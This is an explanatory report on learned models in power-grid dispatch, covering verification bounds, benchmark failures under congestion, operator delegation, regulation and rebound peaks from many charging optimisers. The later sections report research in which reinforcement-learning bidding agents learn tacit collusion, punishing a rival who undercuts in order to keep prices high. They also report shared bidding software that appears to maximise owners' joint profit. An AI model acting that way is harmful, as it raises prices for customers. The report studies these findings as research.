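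The proven bounds couldn't rule out line overloads on the larger systems. On the 793-bus system, the proven maximum voltage violation fell from 53 times the normal voltage to 35 per cent of it, but grids usually allow voltage to vary by only a few per cent. The verifier had at most 300 seconds for each calculation on this system, so more computing time might tighten the bound.

The verified limits also don't cover power balance at individual buses. On the 793-bus system, training on the worst case reduced the neural network's accuracy in matching customers' demand for active power from 89.5% to 84.9%. In a different design, the neural network predicts only the generators' outputs and voltages, and a conventional program calculates the rest of the grid's state. That program balances power exactly, but the verifier can't analyse its calculations, so the design has no proven bound on line flows.

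### A test under heavy load

Researchers have often tested dispatch networks on different systems and with different measures, which makes their results hard to compare. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *ML-OPF-Bench*, ran 11 methods on the linear problem and 12 on the exact one, using the same data and measures for all. The methods included linear regression, plain neural networks, networks trained with penalties, reinforcement learning, projection and solver recovery. They used 10,000 solved cases for training and 1,000 for testing on each of three systems, which had 30, 118 and 300 buses.

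Under normal conditions, low-cost dispatches often violated the grid's limits. On the 300-bus linear problem, linear regression produced dispatches that cost on average 0.003% less than the optimum but broke those limits. Only an infeasible dispatch can cost less than the cheapest feasible one, so a cost below the optimum is a sign of violations.

Extra training data improved accuracy more than feasibility. On the 118-bus exact problem, increasing the training cases from 1,000 to 35,000 reduced a plain neural network's error by 83% but its violations of reactive-power limits by only 43%.

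Liu and colleagues then tested the 118-bus models, without retraining them, on a heavily loaded, congested version of the same system with different operating limits. The table shows the average error in the generators' outputs, relative to their average output. It also shows how far the worst line in each heavy-load case exceeded its rating, averaged over the cases.

| Problem | Method | Error, normal | Error, heavy load | Worst overload, heavy load | Time, heavy load |
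|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Plain network | 0.711% | 78.02% | 146% | 0.4 ms |
| Linear | Network with penalties | 0.364% | 66.40% | 212% | 0.4 ms |
| Linear | Penalties and projection | 0.421% | 13.17% | 0% | 7.4 ms |
| Exact | Plain network | 0.306% | 87.06% | 124% | 13 ms |
| Exact | Network with penalties | 1.088% | 69.08% | 257% | 13 ms |
| Exact | Penalties and solver recovery | 0.000% | 0.000% | 0% | 600 ms |

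On the linear problem, the plain network's dispatches put almost two and a half times the rated flow on the worst line, and the network with penalties overloaded its worst line even more. Both networks' dispatches seemed to cost about 30% less than the optimum, so an operator who watched only the cost would have mistaken the failure for a saving. The program that calculates voltages couldn't find a solution for a graph network's dispatch in any of the heavy-load cases of the exact problem.

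The networks' results worsened much less in a milder test that roughly doubled the variation in load but kept the old limits. Errors, violations and cost gaps typically grew about threefold on the linear problem and twofold on the exact one. The networks could handle somewhat unfamiliar demand but not a congested grid whose limits had changed.

Only projection and solver recovery kept violations low under heavy load. Liu and colleagues point out that both methods received the new limits, while the networks had been trained under the old ones. The comparison therefore supports optimising with current limits, but it doesn't show that the networks inside those two methods performed any better. Projection's dispatches also cost 3.8% more than the optimum on average.

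With solver recovery, the network contributed very little. On the 118-bus and 300-bus exact problems, every proposal failed the check, even under normal conditions, so the program called the solver every time. On the 118-bus system this took 564 milliseconds on average, while a conventional reference solver took 433 milliseconds to solve the problem from scratch.

On the 300-bus system, recovery took about 1,550 milliseconds, compared with 18 for the network alone. Recovery was still about nine times as fast as the reference solver, though the two may not have used the same solving program. It failed in 108 of 1,000 cases, and the program then returned the network's original answer, which had already failed the check. A real control system would need another fallback, such as keeping the previous dispatch or alerting an operator.

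### Making the fallback rare

A learned dispatch network can be useful without always being right, as long as a program catches every bad answer and the solver handles those cases. A better network then makes the system faster because the solver runs less often. If the network and the check take almost no time, a system that needs the solver in 86% of cases is only about 1.2 times as fast as using the solver for everything, while one that needs it in 12% of cases is about eight times as fast.

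Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a graph network, which passes information between connected buses, found feasible answers to the exact problem in 14% of cases before the company's code-writing system, AlphaEvolve, worked on it, and in over 88% afterwards. The announcement says this greatly reduces the need for burdensome later corrections.

The source doesn't name the grid Google used or report how close the answers came to the lowest cost, or whether the tests included outages. Even if 88% of dispatches needed no fallback, a grid that sets a new dispatch every five minutes would need its fallback about 35 times a day. If those cases clustered in storms or at peak demand, the fallback would be needed most often when operators had little time to spare.

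A feasible dispatch can still be too expensive. A program can check its cost against a proven lower bound without solving the optimisation problem. For example, if no feasible dispatch can cost less than $1,000, one that costs $1,010 is at most 1% above the optimum.

A network can supply such a bound by predicting prices. The invented grid from the earlier section needs 100 MWh and can use up to 80 MWh each of coal power at $25 and gas power at $40. If the network predicts an electricity price of $38, the cost of any dispatch that meets demand can be written as

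25 × coal + 40 × gas = 38 × 100 − 13 × coal + 2 × gas

The right-hand side is lowest with 80 MWh of coal and no gas, which gives $2,760. That combination doesn't meet demand, but no feasible dispatch can cost less than $2,760. The cheapest one costs $2,800. The bound holds whatever price the network predicts, though a poor prediction can make it weaker. If the network predicts $45 instead, for example, the bound falls to $2,500.

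However, a weak bound can waste time. With the bound of $2,760, the program can only prove that the $2,800 dispatch is within about 1.4% of the optimum. If the user tolerates a gap of at most 1%, the program sends this case to the solver, even though the dispatch was already optimal.

*Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* tested this design on batches of 240,000 linear dispatch problems for three large European test grids. One trained network proposed dispatches and another predicted the prices for the bound. With a guaranteed gap of at most 1%, the system was 388 to 1,783 times as fast as a conventional solver running on 24 processors. With a 2% limit, it was more than 1,100 times as fast on every grid.

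Those figures come from networks trained for a 1% tolerance. When the user asked for 0.5%, the speed-up fell to between 2 and 64 times because many more cases went to the solver. Networks trained to minimise the gap achieved speed-ups of 82 to 168 times at 0.5%.

The speed-ups don't include training time. On the largest grid, with 9,241 buses, training took 70 minutes, while the conventional solver needed under 12 minutes for the entire batch. A user would have to run about six such batches before the network saved any time. The network may suit planners who simulate thousands of possible days, but its speed matters much less for a single dispatch every five minutes, because the solver is already fast enough at about 0.07 seconds of processor time per case.

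A network's apparent speedup also depends on the solver it is compared with, so a network that seems thousands of times faster than one solver may have a much smaller lead over another. The reference solver in ML-OPF-Bench took 3.3 seconds on a linear problem with only 300 buses, though hardware and timing methods may explain part of the difference between solvers' times.

The certificate covers only the cost of a dispatch in the linear problem, which treats line limits as soft and allows overloads at a very large penalty. A dispatch certified to be within 1% of the optimum can therefore add a small amount of overload. The certificate doesn't cover voltages or reactive power, so operators would still have to check the dispatch against the exact equations.

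### Outages and changed layouts

When a line fails, its power moves to other lines and can overload them, so grid operators plan for the loss of any single line or generator. ML-OPF-Bench leaves such outages to future work, and tests of the self-certifying system varied only demand. In principle, the system's certificate should remain valid after an outage if the program recalculates the bound for the new network layout. Poor predictions would then weaken the bound and send more cases to the solver, but they wouldn't produce a false guarantee.

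Most learned models have no such protection. Seven of the eight earlier methods that Chehade and Zhu compare can't adapt to a new grid layout without retraining, and the eighth can do so only partly. Researchers usually try to solve this with graph networks, because they take the grid's layout as an input.

Learned dispatch models have had mixed results when equipment is missing from the grid. *Towards Generalization of Graph Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) trained a graph network on complete grids and tested it with a single line or generator missing. The optimality gap stayed below 3% on two collections of test cases but reached 6.9% for a 118-bus system in a third, where power flows differed most from the training data.

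Another approach is to have a solver handle the new grid layout in the linear version of the problem, and use a neural network only to turn that answer into a solution of the exact problem. *Residual Correction Models for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) tested this on a 118-bus system with one line or generator missing. Without any training on outages, its model had less than a third of the feasibility error of two other models. Those two improved about 20-fold or more after training on outages, so their weakness came largely from the training data.

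*A hard-constrained NN learning framework for rapidly restoring AC-OPF from DC-OPF* (2026) also starts from the linear answer, so the network receives the change in layout indirectly. During training, an optimisation step finds the closest feasible solution to the exact problem, and the network learns from that solution. The network still has to generalise to linear answers unlike those it trained on.

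Moving a model to an entirely different grid is harder. In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three graph networks on small grids and tested them on an unseen 500-bus grid. The networks had to calculate voltages and power flows for given loads and generator settings, which is only one part of optimal power flow and does not involve choosing a dispatch.

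Scoring the three networks on how well they obeyed the power balance equations helped two of them. Randomly varying the electrical properties of the lines during training reduced one network's error by up to 54.6%. Adding random outages helped one network but sometimes made the other two worse, possibly because some of the altered grids were physically impossible. Training on three small grids together worked about as well as training on the best one alone, but the networks still performed worse than those trained on the 500-bus grid itself.

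Chehade and Zhu's own design, Loop-OPF, handles outages by staying very close to a conventional solver. It repeats a standard method's steps and learns only their size, which in their tests meant learning two numbers for each grid. The grid's layout is an input at every step, so an operator can remove a failed line without retraining the model. On the linear problem, if the steps settle on an answer, it is feasible and has the lowest possible cost whatever step sizes the system has learned, so training affects only how quickly the method reaches it.

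Loop-OPF was tested against two neural networks that also received the new layout, on cases that included outages absent from the training data. On the three congested grids, the average worst overload was between 2.5% and 17.6% for the two neural networks and at most 1.6% for Loop-OPF. Some overloads remained with Loop-OPF because the program stopped after 600 steps, before the answer had fully settled, so a user with a strict line limit would still need a final check.

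In a harder test on a 300-bus system, a single dispatch had to respect the limits both in normal operation and after the loss of any one of 32 heavily used lines. Loop-OPF produced such a dispatch in all 2,000 cases, at almost exactly the lowest cost. Two other learned models did so in only 1.4% and 15.7% of cases. A repair step brought all their dispatches within the limits, but the repaired dispatches cost at least 0.39% more than the optimum.

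All these tests used the linear problem. Chehade and Zhu say the method can also run on the exact problem, but any solution it converges to may be only a local optimum, and they give no test results for that case.

There is little evidence from real grids so far. Sadric, Pütz and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Machine Learning*, reviewed nearly 800 papers on graph-based learning for power systems and listed limited real-world deployment among the open problems. They also found few shared benchmarks and open datasets, which makes many published results hard to reproduce.

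## How much do power grid operators delegate today?

Grid operators already let conventional solvers direct power plants from minute to minute, without a person approving each instruction. Machine-learning models are mostly used to forecast, flag problems or answer staff questions. Neither PJM nor ERCOT, two of the largest US operators, reports using a machine-learning model to send instructions to power plants.

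### Where people still decide

At ERCOT, the five-minute solver and the automatic frequency control direct about 1,250 generating units. People choose the limits and prices beforehand and watch the results. Devices that disconnect faulty or overloaded equipment work independently of the solver, so this arrangement is roughly what the first section called checked autonomy.

Control-room staff handle what the solver's model leaves out. *Insights from PJM Interconnection's Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* (Walter, Cabezas and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states and Washington, D.C. During a violent windstorm in 2022, PJM ordered the utility American Electric Power to cut off some customers because of the risk of cascading outages. PJM's tools and procedures suited one possible failure and one exceeded limit at a time, but the storm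 left operators with 16 transmission outages, 10 possible further failures to guard against and several limits to respect at once.

A method proposed for such cases first calculates how much demand to cut so that all the limits are met at once. Machine learning then suggests alternative sets of feeders (the local lines that supply groups of customers) whose demand adds up to that cut. The tests succeeded, but an internal discussion at PJM suggested that an operator would still have to verify each plan before sending it to a utility, which would put the method at the approval level. The operator would also be approving who loses power, because different sets of feeders can relieve the same overload.

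### Forecasts

ERCOT's machine-learning tool forecasts the charge of each battery as well as the total, averaging the results of seven kinds of model. A separate neural network provides an extra forecast for some extreme weather.

A forecast is only a recommendation when a dispatcher reads it and decides whether to start another plant. Operators delegate more when the forecast goes straight into the solver, because it then changes the dispatch without anyone approving the change, though the solver still enforces its limits.

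Forecast errors can be expensive either way. Santee Cooper, South Carolina's state-owned power and water utility, told reporters that a one-degree error in a temperature forecast can shift its demand by about 100 MW. If that leaves it short in extreme weather, emergency power could cost up to $100,000 an hour. Utility Dive, a trade publication, reports that the utility is adopting a Google weather model and hopes to save millions of dollars a year. Santee Cooper announced the project only in September 2026, so the savings are still only expected.

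A good forecasting model can also become less accurate when electricity use changes. Pandemic restrictions, for example, reduced weekday peak demand in PJM's area by an average of 10.4% between March and May 2020. A model's accuracy may decline gradually, as Walter and colleagues point out, so it is hard to tell when to retrain it or switch to a backup, and alarms help only if somebody has time to act on them.

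A team of volunteers built a model to predict net interchange, the net flow of power between PJM and neighbouring grids. It performed exceptionally well for some of the connections, and PJM planned to put it into production. But the volunteers had other jobs, and PJM had no dedicated staff to evaluate and maintain the model, so PJM ended the project.

### Outage notices and possible failures

Utilities send PJM tickets about equipment outages, and PJM staff read them to find out when new equipment is about to enter service. This is slow and prone to error, but automating it is difficult, partly because so few tickets involve new equipment. If, hypothetically, only 2 tickets in 100 did, a model that labelled every ticket "no" would be 98% accurate but would find none of the new equipment.

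One model in PJM's tests balanced missed cases and false alarms better than the others. However, each company's tickets needed different preparation, which was too complicated for everyday use and could have led the model to treat companies differently. PJM kept relying on human judgment. It also dropped a system that detected unusual demand as a storm crossed the grid, because the alerts gave operators no guidance on what to do.

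ERCOT is using machine learning to look for errors in its solver's input data that its existing rules can miss for months. The new tool examines the inputs together with the resulting prices, and early results suggest it finds the causes of pricing errors faster. If the existing rules keep running, ERCOT is no worse off than before when the new tool misses an error, and a false alarm takes up only staff time.

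Using a model to screen possible equipment failures is riskier, because operators may not study a dangerous case that the model misses. ERCOT has to limit what it studies in real time because calculating the cheapest dispatch that can also withstand such failures is slow. It suggests that machine learning might allow a broader range of studies.

The trade magazine POWER quotes Hendrik Hamann, a chief AI scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory, as saying that operators analyse only a few of what may be billions of plausible scenarios, "which is crazy". His teams have trained models on voltages, power and frequency to predict how a grid will behave without solving each case from scratch. Hamann says the models can run some studies up to a thousand times faster, including those a data centre needs before it can connect to the grid.

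The benefit depends partly on whether the model adds to the engineers' list of cases or replaces it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an operator has time for 300 full simulations and engineers normally choose 200 cases. If a learned model picks the other 100, it can only add to the dangerous cases the engineers would have found. If it picks all 300, it may find more dangerous cases overall but miss some on the engineers' list. Such misses are most likely in unfamiliar conditions, and learned dispatch models did badly in tests on congested grids with changed limits.

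International practice looks similar, though the evidence is older. For CIGRE's *The impact of the growing use of machine learning/Artificial Intelligence*, a working group of this association of grid engineers surveyed 109 participants from 26 countries in late 2022 and early 2023. Of these, 58 were system operators. The group then selected five uses for their maturity and the industry's interest in them:

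- forecasting renewable power
- assessing whether the grid would stay stable after a disturbance
- managing alarms and helping with reports
- inspecting equipment from images
- managing congestion.

CIGRE presents all five as parts of an operator's ordinary workflow.

### Switching advice and text assistants

Operators can sometimes relieve an overloaded line through topology control, which means switching other equipment on or off to change the route the power takes. The number of possible combinations is enormous, so a program that finds good ones quickly could be useful even if a person makes the final choice.

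Siemens Energy is leading a project with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission to build a system that generates switching options and ranks them by risk, technical limits and the operators' preferences. Siemens Energy says that operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it, although the project's title includes the words "Autonomous Topology Control". In the first phase, the partners will build an open-source prototype and compare it with conventional power-flow methods.

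The project belongs to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme for AI in science, which announced 278 projects in July 2026. Several others concern the grid, including one on AI agents for local distribution networks and one on adjusting data centres' workloads to suit the grid. Nearly all the awards fund a first phase that tests whether an idea deserves more money. In Europe, the EU-funded AI4REALNET project is studying AI that assists the human operators of power grids, railways and air traffic control.

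Operators have so far used text assistants for easier tasks. PJM let a group of staff use a chatbot to search its public manuals, tariff and operating agreement, and staff can check its answers against those documents. After several months, PJM judged the chatbot imperfect but potentially a significant help to productivity.

ERCOT also sees a possible role for language models in emergencies, such as recommending when to cut power to customers. Operators would have much less time to check that kind of advice, and ERCOT warns that language models' probabilistic answers and poor adaptation to physics limit their reliability in critical work. Choi, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations*, propose combining a language model with a digital twin, a detailed simulation of the real grid. If the twin matched the grid's current state, it could show that a suggested action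 would overload a line. Choi and colleagues still call for rigorous testing and human oversight.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) and Amazon Web Services plan to test another design, which combines learned models with explicit knowledge of the physics, in the laboratory's grid operations centre. According to AZoM, a science news site, the tools might help operators decide what to do in situations such as wildfires, hurricanes and attacks on the grid. The partners have not yet announced any results.

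### Batteries, data centres and home devices

The owner of a grid battery can delegate more freely than the grid operator, because a bad trading decision doesn't have to cause a bad dispatch. Software can decide when to charge and when to sell without anyone approving each trade. Suppose it buys 100 MWh at $30/MWh, expecting the price to rise, but has to sell at $20/MWh. The owner loses $1,000. If the software offers to deliver 100 MW but the local line has room for only 60 MW, the grid operator's solver accepts only 60 MW.

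If a battery's owner has promised reserve power and the battery turns out to be empty, the loss extends beyond the owner because the grid operator has to find the power elsewhere. This is one reason it helps ERCOT to forecast the charge in every battery.

Data centres can make a similar arrangement through Emerald AI, a company whose software adjusts their power use when a utility asks. The utility and the data centre agree in advance on the maximum size, length and frequency of reductions, and on the minimum notice. The data centre also sets hard limits to protect its critical work. Within those terms, the software can coordinate computing, cooling, batteries and backup generators. The company told Utility Dive that it doesn't directly control the utility's or the data centre's operations, and that utilities "retain full dispatch authority".

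Home batteries, car chargers and heating systems are harder for a grid operator to check. PJM sees total demand by area and at the points where it sets prices, but local utilities usually hold the data on individual customers. ERCOT suggests using machine learning to infer what small devices are doing from drops in substation demand when prices rise. The operator may therefore learn about an automated decision only from its effect on demand. One badly controlled car charger mostly harms its owner, who may find the car uncharged, but many devices responding together can affect the whole grid.

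### What regulators know

In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission decided that it didn't know enough about how utilities use AI and ordered them to report on it twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The first reports were due within 60 days, by mid-November. Each utility must list every use of AI and disclose its policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with common AI governance frameworks.

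Most known uses of AI have little to do with dispatch. They include customer service, predicting outages, inspecting equipment and analysing drone images of vegetation near power lines. The commission's concerns go beyond these uses and include incorrect settings, cyberattacks, fabricated answers and systems that fail in unfamiliar conditions. It said the extent of AI use remained unclear.

The inventories may still contain little information about learned dispatch, because a separate organisation, the New York Independent System Operator, dispatches the state's power plants. The order also defines an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. That definition could include a conventional solver if read literally, so a long inventory wouldn't necessarily mean that a utility relied heavily on learned models.

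Connecticut may conduct a similar review. In October 2026, its attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's regulator to examine AI in electric, gas and water systems (Keller, 2026, *Conn. AG, Advocate Want Utility Regulator To Probe AI Use*). They want details of each AI system and how closely people oversee it (WSHU, 2026, *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies*).

An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities couldn't reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why. This is one person's judgment, not a survey result. Better records could solve part of the problem. If a utility saves the inputs, the model version and any random settings, engineers can repeat the calculation after an accident, but they may still be unable to explain why the model gave that answer.

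### Should operators move faster?

People who want faster adoption argue that the grid is outgrowing its current methods. ERCOT says traditional forecasts often fall short as wind, solar and new kinds of demand make conditions change more quickly. CIGRE's working group says operators face too much data and too many manual tasks. Hamann considers the present method itself a risk, because operators can't prepare for scenarios they never study.

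Todd Hay, a researcher at PNNL, points out that data centres can change their demand sharply within tens of milliseconds, which is too fast for people to react. It is also too fast for a solver that runs every five minutes. This is a strong argument for automatic controls, but they could be conventional ones that don't learn. Hay's own proposal is fairly cautious, with tools that would sort the data and help operators make informed decisions.

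Those who would rather wait to delegate worry most about rare events. Walter and colleagues argue that people must remain involved because a complex grid can produce situations that no model has been trained on, especially in an emergency. They also warn that a learned model's output can be difficult or impossible to explain. ERCOT says this has slowed adoption because, when reliability is at stake, power engineers hesitate to trust recommendations they can't understand.

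CIGRE's group is concerned about how delegation affects operators. It cites a World Economic Forum warning about financial markets, where widespread use of AI has raised fears of over-reliance on technology and a smaller role for human judgment. With less oversight, people may understand less about the effects of the system's decisions. An operator who rarely makes decisions may be poorly prepared to take over when the system fails.

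In the United States, organisations called reliability coordinators have final authority over the grid's reliability. Santee Cooper's chief financial officer said the utility wants to automate routine work while leaving accountability and risk management with people. It also plans to let AI agents carry out some multi-step processes on their own, but declined to say which ones.

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an operator can use a learned model to study thousands more scenarios and still leave emergency decisions to people. The harder disagreement is about decisions that must be made too quickly for a person to review, in situations too unusual for anyone to have tested the model on.

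Staff shortages strengthen both arguments. Automation can free dispatchers from routine tasks, but PJM couldn't find people to maintain a forecast that worked. ERCOT says few of its staff are prepared to develop machine-learning tools, because it has traditionally hired for experience with power systems. Much of its data is also incomplete, inconsistent or hard to access, and it says fixing this should be its top priority. Security standards for critical infrastructure limit its use of cloud computing, so it may have to buy its own expensive computers.

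## What happens when many optimisers act on the same grid?

A car charger can stay within every limit its owner sets and still help overload the transformer that serves the street. Its program takes the electricity price as given and picks the cheapest hour. This works for one car, whose demand is too small to change the price or strain the transformer, but fails when thousands of programs read the same price and pick the same hour.

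Suppose a thousand homes each need to charge a battery at 2 kW for one hour overnight. If every home's optimiser chooses the cheapest hour, the homes draw 2 MW in that hour. If a quarter of them charge in each of four hours, they use the same energy but never draw more than 0.5 MW. A transformer with 1 MW to spare can handle the second pattern but not the first.

Testing each charger separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because 2 kW is well within any home's connection. The limit that matters is on the homes' combined load, and none of their programs includes it as a hard constraint. Better programs could make the peak worse, because they would more consistently pick the same cheapest hour.

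### Rebound peaks in the field

Engineers call the new peak a rebound peak. *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks* (Hirth, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of electric cars that respond to prices. Six studies used field experiments or meter data, and five of those found a new peak.

In 2023, Bailey and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 202 car owners in Alberta. They offered some owners 3.5 cents per kWh for charging at home in off-peak hours, mainly at night. To estimate the effect on the grid, they assigned the cars to hypothetical transformers, ten cars to each. The payment increased off-peak overloads by 133% and more than doubled total overloads. Managed charging, in which owners don't control the timing, halved total overloads.

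In a Dutch trial with 600 households, drawing more than 5 kW between 5 p.m. and 2 a.m. cost extra. People moved their charging to after 2 a.m., and for groups of neighbouring homes, the new overloads outweighed the relief earlier in the evening. In Denmark, meters recorded night-time loads up to 50% above a transformer's rating.

### Delays, limits and responsive prices

The simplest remedy is a random delay. If each of the thousand homes picks one of the four hours at random, about 250 will charge in each hour, and the busiest hour will rarely exceed 300 homes, or 0.6 MW. Random delays work less well on a small transformer. With only ten homes, five or more will pick the same hour on about three nights in ten.

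Jones and colleagues simulated ten local feeders in the United States. When cars started charging as soon as the cheap period began, the peak on the residential feeder rose by 20%, whereas random start times lowered it by 5%. Utilities can also give households different cheap periods. In a simulation of 56 Australian transformers, with an electric car in every home, 34 overloaded when all the cars followed the same cheap period, but staggered start times avoided the overloads.

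A local capacity limit adds the missing constraint. In another simulation, of 50 homes, about eight cars were enough to overload the transformer under ordinary tariffs, but not when each household subscribed to a maximum power. But a fixed limit can waste capacity. Dividing 1 MW of spare capacity equally among a thousand homes gives each 1 kW, so charging takes twice as long even on a night when few neighbours need to charge.

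The one field study without a new peak, in Utrecht, added a network charge that depended on how heavily loaded the transformer was. It also capped the power available at the cheaper rates. The transformers were congested 1.3% of the time, compared with 1.6% under uncontrolled charging.

Wholesale prices can also spread demand, because extra charging makes the cheapest hour more expensive. Suppose 4,500 neighbourhoods like the one above need 9 GWh between them, and prices before any charging are $30, $34, $38 and $42/MWh in four successive hours. Each GW of charging raises that hour's price by $2. If everyone charged in the first hour, its price would reach $48, and owners could have paid less by waiting. The market settles when 5 GW charges in the first hour, 3 GW in the second and 1 GW in the third. The price is then $40 in all three, so nobody can save money by moving. If every neighbourhood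 follows the same pattern, its peak is about 1.1 MW instead of 2 MW.

If only 450 neighbourhoods have chargers, however, their 0.9 GW raises the first hour's price to just $31.80. The first hour is still the cheapest, so each of those neighbourhoods keeps its 2 MW peak.

Hirth found both effects in a much larger simulation using German data for 2025. Of the 38 simulations in the review, 34 kept prices fixed, but in Hirth's model the wholesale price rises with the cube of the national demand left after subtracting wind and solar power. The model follows 100 homes on one transformer, half of them with a car that can charge or sell power back whenever that pays. The table shows how much the cars raised peak demand on the transformer beyond what their extra electricity use would explain.

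| Case | Prices fixed | Prices respond |
|---|---|---|
| Main case | +260% | +5% |
| Cars can charge but not sell power back | +119% | −6% |
| Same cars locally, a quarter as many nationally | +260% | +78% |
| Household demand measured in Zurich | +344% | +41% |
| Power system expected in 2035 | +264% | +43% |

Without the adjustment for extra electricity use, the peak in the main case rises by about a quarter even when prices respond. The model also represents Germany as 190,000 identical local grids, so anything that smooths national demand also smooths the load on each transformer.

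One of the four earlier models with responsive prices removed the new peak, but its price followed demand on the same small grid rather than across a whole country. The other three were less reassuring. For example, Lilienkamp and colleagues found that the price response reduced the national charging peak but didn't remove it, and that up to 7.8 GW of charging still had to move to protect transformers. The effect also depends on electricity retailers predicting how their customers' cars will respond and bidding accordingly. Hirth says anecdotal evidence suggests that they don't do this yet. Alberta's fixed payment couldn't respond to demand, so its results don't contradict Hirth's.

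### RAND's two models

Shifting demand can still help the grid as a whole. *The use of AI for improving energy security* (Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues, 2024) tested several uses of AI in a computer model of the power system. RAND, the research organisation that published the study, describes the results for one very cold week in Europe.

Load reduction, in which AI adjusts heating and cooling in commercial and industrial buildings, more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by about 10%. Load shifting, which moves demand to cheaper hours, barely changed prices but improved reserves and prevented sharp swings in demand. Automatic control of wind turbines saved almost nothing, though van Soest and colleagues say their method's limits may explain why they found no benefit from AI on the supply side. Combining the applications did not necessarily improve energy security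 in every respect, so a planner can't add up their separate benefits.

*AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a later RAND paper by Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025), examines what happens as more companies on a grid adopt AI. It adapts an existing model in which generators decide how much power to produce and load aggregators decide how much demand to serve. Each generator's and aggregator's payoff includes a large penalty for any mismatch between total supply and demand.

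At each step, the program picks one operator at random to reconsider its action while the others keep theirs. The operator chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(T × payoff), where T is a fixed number. Actions with higher payoffs are therefore more likely, but a bad one is always possible. Operators with AI can choose from every possible action, while those without it can only choose actions close to their current one.

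Tapia and colleagues tested between one and twelve AI-equipped operators of each kind and ran every setting 50 times for 1,000 steps. They measured the grid's performance with a single welfare score, whose best value was close to zero. With few AI-equipped operators, the score rose towards that value and stayed there. As their number grew, in more runs the score dropped to about −4.5 million and stayed there.

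The model's explanation is that an operator with a wide choice of actions occasionally makes a very large mistake, which the next operator may be unable to offset. The next operator may be the wrong kind, be limited to small changes, or make a mistake too. RAND's article says that operators without AI struggled to make sense of the others' moves, but the model does not represent confusion. Tapia and colleagues suggest that the operators without AI steadied the grid because their mistakes were small.

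They also modelled three other benefits of AI: faster decisions, more reliable communications and a higher chance of choosing the best action. None of these caused the drop. When AI-equipped operators could only choose actions close to their current one, the score settled at about −970,000. This was much better than −4.5 million but much worse than the roughly −15,000 the grid reached with few AI-equipped operators and no such restriction.

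These results are weak evidence about machine learning, because the operators with AI don't learn. They have more options and sometimes choose badly. Tapia and colleagues also couldn't fully reproduce the original model's results, and their version could fall to the low score even before they added AI. The score has no real-world unit, and the model doesn't include overloaded lines or blackouts. Still, the results support limiting how far any one participant can change its output or demand in a single step.

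### Learning to keep prices high

Software can also harm customers even when the grid stays within all its limits. In many electricity markets, the solver minimises cost using prices that the generators choose. If every generator offers power at its true cost, the result is the competitive price. A generator that asks for more risks losing sales to a rival, unless the rival also keeps its price high.

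Suppose, with invented numbers, that two generators each earn $10,000 a day while both bid high. If one undercuts the other, it earns $15,000 that day. The other then bids low for five days, during which the one that undercut earns $4,000 a day. Over the six days it earns $35,000, compared with the $60,000 it would have earned if both had kept bidding high.

Reinforcement learning can find this pattern by trial and error. If a policy uses recent prices as an input and its training counts future profits, bids that start a price war earn less reward than bids that avoid one. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it doesn't require the programs to communicate or anyone to tell them to cooperate.

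Seredyński and Tsaousoglou (2026), in *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets*, looked for it in a simulated market with four generators on a seven-bus grid. Each generator's policy received its own past bids, output and profits, along with the price at every bus, but not its rivals' bids. The researchers trained the policies for 100,000 market rounds in each of 18 scenarios, then chose three suspicious scenarios for closer tests.

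High prices alone don't prove collusion, because a generator can also charge more when congested lines keep competitors out. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou therefore forced one generator to bid for the highest immediate profit and watched how the others responded. In two scenarios, both with low demand, rivals punished it by cutting their bids, which reduced its profit, and later raised them again. In the third scenario, they did not punish it.

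They also retrained the policies with almost no memory and almost no weight on future profits. The punishments disappeared, but bids didn't consistently fall. Much of the extra profit therefore came from the grid's limits, even in the two scenarios that looked like collusion. Without those limits, prices were only modestly above the competitive level in most scenarios.

Demand and costs never changed within a scenario, which made the rivals' behaviour easier to learn. In a market that runs every five minutes, 100,000 rounds would take almost a year. A company could train its policy in a simulator instead. However, *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a survey of the field, describes research in which collusion broke down when policies moved from training to the market. The survey also finds little evidence that many companies set prices with Q-learning, the method used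 in most of the earlier experiments. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports no consensus on whether algorithmic collusion exists or leads to harmful prices.

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou used a newer method, but part of their training program could use data from the whole market, including data that competitors would normally keep from one another. Competitors who buy their bidding software from the same company may not keep such data as separate.

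### Shared software in Australia

Many battery owners already leave their bidding to software. In Australia's National Electricity Market, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software supplier is known. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, used the market's five-minute records to test whether batteries with the same software but different owners compete with each other.

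The test takes power that a battery had offered above the market price, lowers the offer until the power would sell, and recalculates the market outcome. Suppose the extra sale would earn the battery's owner $100 but, by lowering the market price, cost other owners with the same software $150. A program that maximised its customers' combined profit would forgo the sale, even though an independent competitor would make it.

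Eschenbaum writes the program's objective as the owner's profit plus λ times the profit of the other owners who use the same software. λ is 0 if the owners compete independently and 1 if the software fully maximises their joint profit. In the evening peak, the estimated λ was close to 1, but only where one supplier's software controlled more than about 30% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below that share, there was no sign of joint behaviour. Above about 70%, too few separate owners remained for a reliable test.

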